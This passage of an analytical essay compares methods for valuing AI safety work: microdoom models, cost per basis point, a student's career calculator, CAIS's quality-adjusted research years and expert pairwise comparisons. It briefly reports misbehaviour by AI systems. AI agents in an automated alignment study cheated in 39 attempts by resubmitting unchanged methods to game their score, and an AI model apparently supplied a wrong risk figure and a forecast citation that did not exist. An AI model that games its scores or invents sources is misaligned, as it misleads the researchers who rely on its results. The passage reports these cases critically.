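The linear model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 points and that every new person would contribute equally, which gives 10 microdooms each. The logarithmic curve removes only 5.8 points over the same growth, but it gives the next worker five times as much because the earliest new arrivals get most of the credit.

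Jurkovic concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom in every model. But the agreement between the models is weak evidence, since all three assume that the field can reduce risk by at least 10 percentage points. If the reduction at the field's ideal size were 0.4 percentage points instead of 20, the logarithmic model would give one microdoom per additional professional, and a smaller reduction would give less than one.

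### A price from the size of the community

Sempere's median price of about $27 million per basis point comes from four guesses in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*:

- The AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Members have worked in the field for an average of 3 to 7 years.

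Multiplying the last three gives the money spent so far. Dividing that by the basis points removed gives the price per basis point, which Sempere estimates at $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

The geometric midpoints of the three spending ranges are about 1,700 people, $102,000 a year and 4.6 years, for a total of roughly $810 million. At the median price, this money has bought about 30 basis points. Sempere set the upper limit at 2 percentage points after ruling out 5 or more as clearly too high. Jurkovic's figure of 10 percentage points for 350 workers is five times that limit.

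SoGive had doubts about all four inputs. It suspected that the community had removed more risk and was smaller than Sempere assumed, and that its members had shorter careers, all of which would lower the price. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

Sempere's table also reports a mean price of about $94 billion per basis point, some 3,500 times the median. A few runs of the simulation dominate this mean because the community achieves almost nothing in them, which makes the price per basis point enormous. A funder with a fixed budget needs the average number of basis points that a dollar buys instead. In the same simulation, $1 million buys 0.136 basis points on average, or one basis point per $7.4 million. A funder who looked only at the $94 billion would reject work that looks attractive on Sempere's own inputs.

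These prices are averages over all past spending, so the same benefit may cost more with the next grant. On a logarithmic curve like Jurkovic's, the 1,701st person adds about a seventh of the average, which would raise the median price to around $200 million. Sempere argues, however, that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, probably does at least as well as the community average because it selects talented people. There is no data on which effect is larger. The estimate also includes only the community's benefits, although Sempere accepts that the community may have done more harm than good.

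### A student's career calculator

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* applies the top-down method to a single career in much more detail. Hazem Hassan, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, published it in April 2026 with a spreadsheet that lets readers change the assumptions. Hassan chose inputs meant to be sceptical, so that the answer would be a lower limit. It was still $13.6 million in donation-equivalent dollars, the amount a donor would have to give to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good.

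| Input | Default value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Length of career | 3.6 years | Graduation in May 2029, AGI around 2033 |
| Career adjusted for productivity | 1.7 years | Publication counts for Norwegian academics |
| The field's total effort | 15,000 adjusted years | Hassan's estimate |
| Fall in risk per doubling of effort | 5% | A comment on a forum post |
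| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | Hassan's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and guesses about other risks |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the work people do. Hassan assumes a researcher's career ends when AGI arrives, on the view that AI will then either solve the remaining problems or kill everyone.

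The productivity adjustment uses a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, where the less prolific half of academics produced 15% of the output, or 0.30 times the average per person. Hassan weights the first two years by 0.30 and the rest by 0.70, so 3.6 years count as about 1.7 years (2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70).

The number of people at stake is based on an assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and an assumed 2% risk in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. Together these give about 165 billion future people. Half of that, to account for a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, plus the 8 billion people alive now is about 90 billion.

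The inputs multiply as follows:

1. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is 0.000164 of a doubling.
2. At 5% per doubling, this cuts the risk by a relative 0.00082%.
3. With a risk of 0.75%, the cut is 0.061 microdooms.
4. Counting only the 30% that nobody else would have done leaves 0.018 microdooms.
5. Among 90 billion people, this saves about 1,655 lives.
6. At $4,000 per life, the career is worth $6.6 million.

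This is about half of the $13.6 million that Hassan reports. Rounding explains little of the gap, since compounding the 5% exactly gives $6.8 million. The post does not show where the remaining factor of two comes from.

Hassan's discount on donations doesn't explain the discrepancy either. Hassan values a GiveWell donation at 74% of its face value, because AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donation saved. But Hassan applies this discount later, when converting the $13.6 million into $18.4 million of donations, or $5.1 million for each year of the career. With the printed inputs, the yearly figure is about $2.5 million.

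One of the sceptical cases also looks wrong. Hassan writes that lowering the reduction per doubling from 5% to 3% cuts the yearly figure from $5.1 million to $1 million. The value of a career is proportional to this input, so the yearly figure should be about $3 million.

Neither discrepancy overturns Hassan's conclusion, because few graduates can donate even $2.5 million a year. Hassan also tried a catastrophe risk of 0.38%, which forecasters with strong track records gave in a tournament as the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. With that risk and 3% per doubling, the printed inputs give about $750,000 a year. But if a donor counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the figure falls to about $67,000, which a successful entrepreneur could donate. So under these sceptical assumptions, the case for the career depends on giving weight to future generations.

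The comparison also favours the career because the alternative it considers is donating to global health. Several readers pointed out that someone who accepts the calculation could donate to safety research instead. If $150,000 a year would pay for an equally good researcher, donating that sum would do as much as becoming one. Hassan replied that the comparison with GiveWell was meant for people who care about global development but doubt the risk from AI.

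### The wrong risk figure

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety told Hassan that the group had never given the 0.75% figure used in the calculator. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The group dropped the highest and lowest of eleven forecasters' answers, then took the geometric mean of the odds. The answers ranged from 3%, which is four times the calculator's figure, to 91.5%. Among the five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before they joined, the combined figure was 14%.

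Hassan could not say where the 0.75% came from, and thought it had probably gone unchecked while the AI model Claude was finding sources. The post also cited a Samotsvety AGI forecast dated January 2026 that did not exist; the group's real forecast was from January 2023. Hassan left the original text in place under a correction, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

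Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the value of the career by 33. The result from the printed inputs rises from $6.6 million to about $220 million, and Hassan's reported total would rise from $13.6 million to about $450 million. With 14%, the printed inputs give about $124 million. The substitution is rough because the calculator assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and a takeover might not.

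The correction strengthens Hassan's case for a safety career, but the error is still worrying. It went uncorrected for almost six weeks, and the person who found it recognised the source rather than noticing that the result looked wrong. Nobody has an independent idea of what a safety career is worth, so $13.6 million looks no less plausible than $450 million.

### How much does doubling the field help?

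Once the risk figure is corrected, Hassan's calculator and Jurkovic's logarithmic model give similar estimates of the effect of doubling the field. In Jurkovic's model, each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. In Hassan's, it removes 5% of the existing risk, which is 0.04 points if the risk is 0.75% but 1.25 points if it is 25%. The models still give different estimates of one person's share. Jurkovic adds one worker to 350, whereas Hassan adds 1.7 years of work to 15,000, or about one part in 8,800. With a 25% risk, a career in Hassan's model averts about 2 microdooms before the adjustment for replaceability, compared with 49 in Jurkovic's.

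The agreement on doubling is not evidence that the figure is right. Hassan was least confident in this input and wrote that nobody had measured it. The 5% comes from a reader's comment on a 2022 forum post by Jordan Taylor, which offered 5% to 10% per doubling as an illustration. Measuring the effect directly would require comparing how often catastrophes occur across many worlds with different amounts of safety research.

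Going from one year of research to 15,000 takes almost 14 doublings. If each doubling cut the risk by 5%, the field has already halved it. If each cut it by 10%, the field has removed more than three quarters of it. Someone who finds these totals implausible could argue that the early doublings achieved less, but then there is little reason to expect 5% from the next one.

Other estimates start from a direct guess at the field's total effect. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* measures it in years of life and treats extinction as otherwise certain. In the cautious case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, and each saves an expected 830 years of life. In the central case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%, and each saves an expected 5 million years. The second result is about 6,000 times the first. A factor of 250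 comes from the guess about the field's effect, 4 from the number of researchers, and 6 from the years of life at stake.

The table gives these estimates in the same units. The total for Hassan's calculator assumes the 5% applied from the first year of research. The calculator's value per person is shown before the adjustment for replaceability.

| Estimate | Risk removed by the whole field | Microdooms per person |
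|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, logarithmic model | 10.2 points | 49 (marginal) |
| Jurkovic, Pareto model | 10 points | 286 (average) |
| Sempere, medians | 0.3 points | 1.8 (average) |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, central case | 2.5 points | 10 (average) |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, cautious case | 0.01 points | 0.01 (average) |
| Hassan's calculator, 0.75% risk | 0.8 points | 0.06 (marginal) |

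The highest estimate of value per person is almost 30,000 times the lowest. Part of this gap comes from different headcounts and from confusing average with marginal value, but the largest part comes from a thousandfold disagreement about how much the field as a whole achieves. All of these calculations assume that more safety work lowers the risk, an assumption that several readers of Hassan's post disputed.

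### Why the method suits careers but not experiments

Estimates this uncertain can still settle some career choices. If a safety career is worth millions of dollars a year and the alternative is to donate $20,000, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 50 without changing the decision. Hassan similarly suggested that people choosing between careers that reduce different existential risks should act on the numbers only if one career comes out at least five times better.

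*How much does work in AI safety help the world* proposes a test that does not depend on how many people will live in the future. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over what happens. A career with much less than a one in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe is therefore probably a poor use of one person's share of that influence. Hassan's 0.018 microdooms is about 180 times this level, and even the lowest figure in the table is 100 times it. But the test is easy to pass, so passing it does not show that safety research is better than another promising career.

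Some versions of the method account for where a person works. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* considers when AGI and a solution to alignment are likely to arrive, how large a part the person's organisation plays in finding that solution, and how much the person helps the organisation. This can distinguish a job at an important laboratory from one at a marginal laboratory, but it doesn't help the person choose a project after accepting the job.

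Suppose two average researchers have six months to run one of two experiments. One would test whether a deception detector works on a new kind of model, and the other would repeat a test whose result everyone already expects. Either would take one year of research labour in total, so Hassan's calculator values both at 0.036 microdooms before adjusting for replaceability. The value would also be the same whether the experiment succeeded or failed, because the calculation uses the amount of labour and not the findings.

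Better estimates of the field's total effect would not help rank the two experiments, because the total multiplies the value of both equally. The researchers could give the more promising experiment a higher weight, but then the weight alone would decide the ranking. Hassan's weights could not favor the more promising experiment, since they are based on how much academics publish and not on what their papers are about.

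A reader of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* asked whether most safety researchers were really working on ordinary product safety. The author replied that about 2,000 people worked in the field, and that anyone who thought only 200 of them were doing something worthwhile could adjust the estimate. This adjustment gives each of the 200 ten times as much credit and the other 1,800 none, so a funder would have to know which 200 they were before making it.

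## Quality-adjusted research years

A funder deciding which 200 researchers deserve the credit needs weights for who does the work and what they work on. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, published cost-effectiveness models that include such weights. CAIS had commissioned the models to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety, such as courses, prizes and conference events. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY).

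### How the unit works

A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (preventing deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* adjusts for differences from this standard by multiplying seven factors.

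| Factor | What counts as 1 | Other values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | In proportion to hours |
| Scientist-equivalence | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | From 0 to 100, depending on the topic |
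| Productivity | The researcher's peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time | Research today | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The probability of staying |

Scientist-equivalence, ability and relevance are defined as conversion rates. A professor's weight of 10 means that CAIS would trade ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of a professor's.

The expected number of QARYs from one person is

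$$Q = s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

Here *s* is scientist-equivalence and *a* is ability, which the formula treats as constant. The factors inside the integral, which can change over the 60 years, are research labour (*h*), relevance (*r*), productivity (*p*), the time discount (*d*) and the probability that the person still works in AI (*k*). A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce with it, minus the number they would have produced without it.

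The post illustrates this with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would start work in two years and retire 58 years later. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. The other factors are all 1, so each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Together, the ten students add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

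The example leaves out discounting. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, those 58 years of work are worth only about 2.9 years of work done today, and the programme's score falls from 58 to about 2.9 per $1 million.

### Undergraduate stipends, step by step

One of the real programmes, the ML Safety Student Scholarship, pays undergraduates to do research on machine learning safety. The model sets the programme's budget at $50,000 and calculates its score in four steps.

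1. With the real costs and student numbers, but the invented programme's 1.16 QARYs per student, the scholarship produces 28 QARYs, or 560 per $1 million. This implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each.
2. The model then estimates each student's chances of pursuing safety research seriously, entering a leading PhD programme and getting a research job. The score rises to 2,600, as if each student counted as 0.09 of a scientist instead of 0.02.
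3. Adding ability and relevance raises the score to 18,000. These students have about average ability, so almost all of this sevenfold increase comes from relevance.
4. Adding productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the time discount cuts the score to 340, or 17 QARYs in total.

The last step divides the score by more than 50 because most of the research is years away. It reduces the score of a summer course for undergraduates by a similar factor. It divides the score of a university student group by only about 20, because some members are already PhD students and will start research sooner.

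### From 4.7 to 29,000

The table combines the results for students with those in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). Trojans are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
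| ML Safety Scholars, or MLSS (summer course) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years (baseline) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year (baseline) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
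| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social scores about 6,000 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship. Most of this gap comes from the cost per participant, roughly $80,000 for Atlas and $15 for the social. CAIS did not conclude that it should fund only socials, partly because a bigger budget would not attract proportionately more people. CAIS meant to use the models to support its decisions rather than to determine them.

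People with experience of running the programmes estimated the number of participants and which topics they would study with and without the programme. CAIS gave its views on the relevance of each topic, the ability of participants and the discount rate. The student post describes most of the assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which the modellers then adjusted for consistency and for differences between the views of CAIS staff and outsiders. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme, so the modellers leaned towards optimistic assumptions where they were very unsure.

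*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs* concedes that asking practitioners how a programme changed people's research is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommends comparing participants' research before and after the programme with a control group's. This would replace the guesses about behaviour with evidence, but CAIS would still have to judge how relevant each topic is.

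### Testing the weights

The estimate for the NeurIPS social shows how a small assumed change in research relevance can produce a large benefit. The published steps imply that about 300 people attend and that the average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists, since many are professors. A reader who examined the code found that the model assumes the event raises the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, an increase of 0.051. After discounting, the rest of a career amounts to about 4.3 years. Multiplying 300 × 2.2 × 0.051 × 4.3 gives about 145, close to the published 150 QARYs. That is about half a QARY per attendee, which the reader found surprisingly large. The attendance estimate included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

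The social would still rank first if a professor counted as only one scientist. The average attendee would then count as at most one scientist, and the social's score would fall by more than half, to 13,000 or less. The social's score would have to fall to about a ninth of its current level to drop below the workshop's current score. The assumed change in relevance could easily be wrong by a factor of about nine, since nobody measured it.

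Relevance can also change the ranking of two otherwise similar projects. CAIS compares the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose topic it gives a relevance of 10, with an imaginary prize for research on making AI systems averse to seeking power, which it gives a relevance of 100. The imaginary prize costs less but produces 490 QARYs instead of 26. That is almost 19 times as many, rather than ten times, because many entrants already work on trojans. The average relevance of their research is 5.05, so moving 2% of it to a topic rated 10 raises the average by 0.1, while moving it to one rated 100 raises the average by 1.9.

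*Cost-effectiveness of student programs* acknowledges that two plausible views of relevance could give the same programme values that differ by a factor of 1,000. A funder who rated trojans at 100 and power aversion at 10 would prefer the other prize. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, because relevance is one of its inputs.

The discount rate matters most when comparing students with professionals. An undergraduate entering their third year would finish a PhD in about eight years. At a discount rate of 20% a year, one research year now is worth six research years then. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one research year now is worth only 0.23 of a research year then. The two assumptions give values for the student's later work that differ by a factor of 26.

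CAIS defends its rate by arguing that new research topics often grow exponentially, so early researchers have more influence. It suggests that the field studying models' internal computations might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. On this reasoning, even 30% is plausible. Others think that the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models and better concepts. The model may also count some of the benefit twice, because the growth argument gives early researchers credit for attracting later ones, who earn QARYs for their own work.

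A lower discount rate would probably put the undergraduate stipends ahead of the Trojan Detection Challenge. At the default rate, the stipends score 340 and the challenge scores 390, but before the final step, which includes discounting, the stipends had 18,000 and the challenge had 5,500. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes if the rate is very high, and joint last if it is very low.

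The modellers also varied some less controversial inputs. They changed the fixed costs and the gap in value between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about 3.2, and the chances of getting a research job by a factor of about 1.3. Most of the student results moved by less than a factor of 3.2, which the post calls "surprisingly stable". But the stipends score only 2.4 times as high as the student group, so a shift within that range could still reverse their order.

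### Why one year can count as 84

Several readers asked how funding one scientist for one year could produce 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). This imaginary scientist has ten times the average ability and switches from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which have a relevance of 10. Multiplying ability by relevance gives 100, and discounting within the year and slightly less than peak productivity reduce this to 84.

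The PhD student is just as able and works on the same topic for five years, but produces only 8.7 QARYs. One of the modellers explained this with a rough calculation: 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (being a student) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (time discount) = 12.5. The modeller wrote that more precise inputs would give 8.4. But the average discount factor over five years at 20% is about 0.6, which raises the result to 15. To get 8.7, the student's productivity, counting any time not spent on research, would have to average about 0.29 instead of 0.5.

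Another reader wrote that they could not find the tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting appeared to be 1, but nobody replied. The assumption matters because the post concludes that MLSS is less cost-effective than funding researchers directly. If the scientist had average ability, they would score 17 per $1 million, slightly below the course's 19.

### The AI Safety Camp comparison

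Outsiders have found the unit hard to use correctly. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, studied a programme that puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. The camp's organisers paid for the assessment. Of 101 participants in three online camps, 21 first published research on AI or AI safety after attending. Excluding those with earlier research experience left 8 who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin therefore estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher.

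When a reader asked how this compared with the CAIS results, Holton assumed that each new researcher would do ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of work and cost $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton called this similar to the CAIS estimate for the MLSS course, but it is more than 17 times the course's final score of 19. Holton had not read the full CAIS post and may have used the course's score before the adjustments for relevance and time, which was 270, or the final score of the undergraduate stipends, which was 340.

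Joel Becker pointed out that Holton had not allowed for the lower weight of research engineers, and that ten discounted years are impossible at the CAIS rate. Even an endless career would be worth only 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 years. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that only half of the new researchers would become scientists, which gave about 75 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million. Holton added that a three-year delay before they started work would halve this to about 38.

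At $60,000 per researcher, the report's highest cost, the same calculation gives 19, which is also MLSS's score. At $6,000 it gives about 190. The match with MLSS means little, because Holton's calculation has no weight for relevance. If the camp's graduates work on topics that CAIS rates at 10, all of the camp's scores are ten times too low. QARY scores for a camp and a course are comparable only if the same person sets the weights for both.

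### Labour and findings

CAIS considered basis points of existential risk and chose QARYs because they require fewer assumptions. To estimate a programme's effect in basis points, CAIS would have to say how research reduces risk. It is easier to find out how many people a programme reaches and what they go on to study, and CAIS can learn this soon enough to improve the next programme. CAIS acknowledges that the work of politicians or lobbyists has no value in QARYs, and suggests that a funder could set a fixed conversion rate between QARYs and other goods.

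The QARY is a reasonable unit for training programmes, whose main product is labour. It is much less useful for choosing experiments because, like Hassan's career calculator, it counts labour and not findings. A year that an average scientist spends on trojans at peak productivity counts as about 10 QARYs before discounting, whether the scientist finds a reliable way to detect them or learns nothing because of a mistake in the data.

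Some research has results that can be measured directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the results to choose the next one.

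The agents' score is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gaps closed. If a method closes 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gaps on three benchmarks, the arithmetic mean is 0.47 but the geometric mean is 0.33. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so the agents cannot succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

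Another advantage of the geometric mean is that when two methods for the same failure both improve every benchmark, dividing by the size of the gaps cannot change which one ranks higher, because it multiplies both scores by the same constant. Giving each benchmark equal weight can still change the ranking.

Comparisons between failures are much weaker. Improving from 0.9 to 0.95 closes half of a model's gap, as does improving from 0.2 to 0.6, although the second change is eight times as large. The ten failures also involve several small models, and the score does not reflect how much harm each failure would do. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each failure separately. When agents had to fix all ten at once in a larger model, the researchers rejected any method that made one failure significantly worse. This rule prevents agents from worsening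 a serious failure to improve several minor ones, but it cannot be used to decide which failure most deserves the next month's work.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20%.

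The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best would appear about 5 points better than it was, which is too little to explain a lead of 65 points. For all ten failures, the leading methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

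The researchers in the study also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas made no detectable difference as starting points for the agents. Under QARYs, the experienced researchers would still get credit for every hour they spent on those ideas.

### A research year when agents do the work

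A QARY is 2,000 hours of standard labour. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for 2,000 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, or $8,000 for the same number of hours, not counting the hardware for training models. Anthropic reports that an earlier experiment cost about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, including training. At that rate, 2,000 hours cost about $45,000.

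The CAIS table has no weight for an agent. One could be set by comparing how long humans and agents take to produce equally good results. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents worked at once, so this took 32 agent-hours per failure. The 28 researchers had at most 224 hours between them for seven failures, also 32 per failure. On this crude measure, an agent-hour is worth about as much as an hour from an experienced researcher, at less than a thirtieth of the price. But the agents could test their ideas and the humans could not, so the comparison probably overstates the agents' ability.

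The QARY formula adds up labour without diminishing returns, so a thousand agents count as a thousand times as much as one. In practice agents tend to repeat each other, so the same weight would not apply to the next thousand hours. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods in the study trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Some of the labour had no value or negative value. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

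Cheap agents also weaken the main reason for counting labour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has more promising directions than people to pursue them. If the field is short of researchers, research years are the right thing to count. But if anyone can buy 2,000 hours of competent work for $8,000, progress may depend more on computing power and on people who can design good tests. A benchmark that lets agents work productively for months might then be worth far more than the researcher-hours that went into it.

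The agents in these experiments had a score to improve, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that people find hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work on such tasks with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A developer who relied on that work could wrongly conclude that a dangerous system was safe. More hours of such research would increase the number of QARYs while making a catastrophe more likely.

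## Asking experts to compare works, grants and researchers

Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) give the same value to a year that produces a discovery and a year that produces nothing, and one organisation's staff chose the weights. Another way to build a scale is to ask several experts to compare results. Hardly anyone can say how many basis points of existential risk a paper removed, but many researchers will say that one paper was worth ten times as much as another.

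### Turning ratios into a scale

To build a scale from such answers, an analyst picks one item as the reference and sets its value at 1. If an expert says that another item is ten times as valuable, that item gets a value of 10. If the expert never compared an item with the reference, the analyst can multiply the ratios along a chain of comparisons that links the two. Choosing a different reference changes the unit but not the ranking.

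Different chains usually give different values. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, gives an example in which three chains connect item B to the reference, A. In one, B is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times A, which makes B worth 60. Another chain gives 5 × 4 = 20. The expert also compared B with A directly and said 25. Sempere combines the three with a geometric mean:

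$$(60 \times 20 \times 25)^{1/3} \approx 31$$

The ordinary average of the expert's three answers for how much B is worth compared with A (60, 20 and 25) is 35, but that result depends on how the analyst worded the questions. If the expert had said how much A was worth compared with B, the answers would be 1/60, 1/20 and 1/25, and their ordinary average would be about 1/28 rather than 1/35. The geometric mean is consistent under either wording, giving 31 for B compared with A and 1/31 for A compared with B.

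The method works only if every value is positive. If a paper did harm, experts can't say how many times better a useful paper was, and the geometric mean can't be used.

### Six researchers and fifteen documents

In March 2022 Sempere tried the method on six researchers from the effective altruism community, including Linch Zhang, who had asked for the price of a basis point. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. The reference document was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how a measure can stop being useful once people optimise for it.

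Fifteen documents form 105 pairs. Sempere's app used a sorting algorithm to choose which pairs to show, so one participant, Gavin Leech, answered only 36 questions. The algorithm also prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

Sempere originally hoped to turn the group's combined answers into a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how much the group would value a new project, and funders could pay for it accordingly. The group already had some influence, since Sempere expected its members to direct several million dollars in grants.

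The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, with some exceptions, such as a post by Zhang that Zhang valued more highly than the others did. They disagreed much more about how much the documents differed in value. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best document was worth about 126,000 times the worst. Leech's covered 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

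A commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry by arguing that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered a topic over 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these factors assumes that a document's value is proportional to each of them. Someone who only answers "ten times" or "a million times" doesn't have to defend that assumption. Another reader pointed to an essay arguing that charities within one field usually differ by less than a factor of five.

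Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons implied that a document was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times another, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. One of Leech's chains implied a ratio of 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000, but Leech's direct answer was 10. The geometric mean of Leech's two figures is about 707, which is roughly 70 times the direct answer and a seventieth of the chained one.

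Some of the disagreement may have arisen because Sempere had not said whether "value" meant total value, counterfactual value or Shapley value (a way of dividing credit among contributors), which confused some participants. The difference is enormous for Shannon's work. Its total value includes much of modern communications, but its counterfactual value depends on how soon someone else would have had the same ideas. One participant admitted having very little intuition about this. Getting information theory earlier might also have made dangerous kinds of AI more likely, in which case no positive ratio would be right.

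### Treating inconsistency as noise

The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposed a better way to combine such answers. Moss assumes that each expert has a stable value for every item but reports the ratios with random errors. After taking logarithms, this gives

$$\ln d_{ij} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sigma\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *d* is the ratio the expert gives for items *i* and *j*, each β is the logarithm of an item's value, ε is a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and σ measures how inconsistent the expert is. An analyst can estimate all the values at once with ordinary linear regression, as long as a chain of comparisons links each item to the reference.

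Unlike Sempere's method, the regression gives less weight to longer chains of comparisons. Each comparison adds an error, so a chain of three has three times the variance of a direct answer and should get a third of the weight. Applied to Leech's two conflicting figures alone, this rule gives a ratio of about 84 instead of 707.

Five of the six researchers had a σ between 0.86 and 1.04, which means their answers were typically off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's σ was 2.22, or a factor of about 9. Removing four of Leech's answers lowers it to 0.87, so Sempere's description of Leech as generally consistent is still fair.

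Moss advises people not to try to be consistent. Someone who remembers earlier answers and calculates the next one from them looks reliable but adds no information. For the same reason, Moss sees no need to prevent circular rankings, and would allow the same question to be asked twice if enough time passes in between.

Even after the regression, the values remain very uncertain. Leech's answers put Shannon's work at between 135 and 150,000 times the value of the reference paper, with 95% confidence. When Moss pooled all six researchers' answers, the interval narrowed to between 44 and 10,740 times, which is still too wide for a funder to use in setting a budget.

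Moss was nevertheless impressed by how well the researchers agreed. Their concordance was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between pairs, it ranged from 0.40 for Leech and Moorhouse to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin.

The concordance of 0.70 is high largely because the documents differed so much in value. Concordance depends on how much raters disagree relative to the spread of the values they are rating, and it is easy to see that Shannon's work matters more than a forum comment. If the documents had been a quarter as spread out on the logarithmic scale and the researchers had disagreed as much, the concordance would have been about 0.13. The real fall would probably be smaller, because people may judge similar items more accurately than very different ones. But funders mostly choose between similar proposals, and the 0.70 doesn't show that experts would agree about those.

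### Nine grants and two methods

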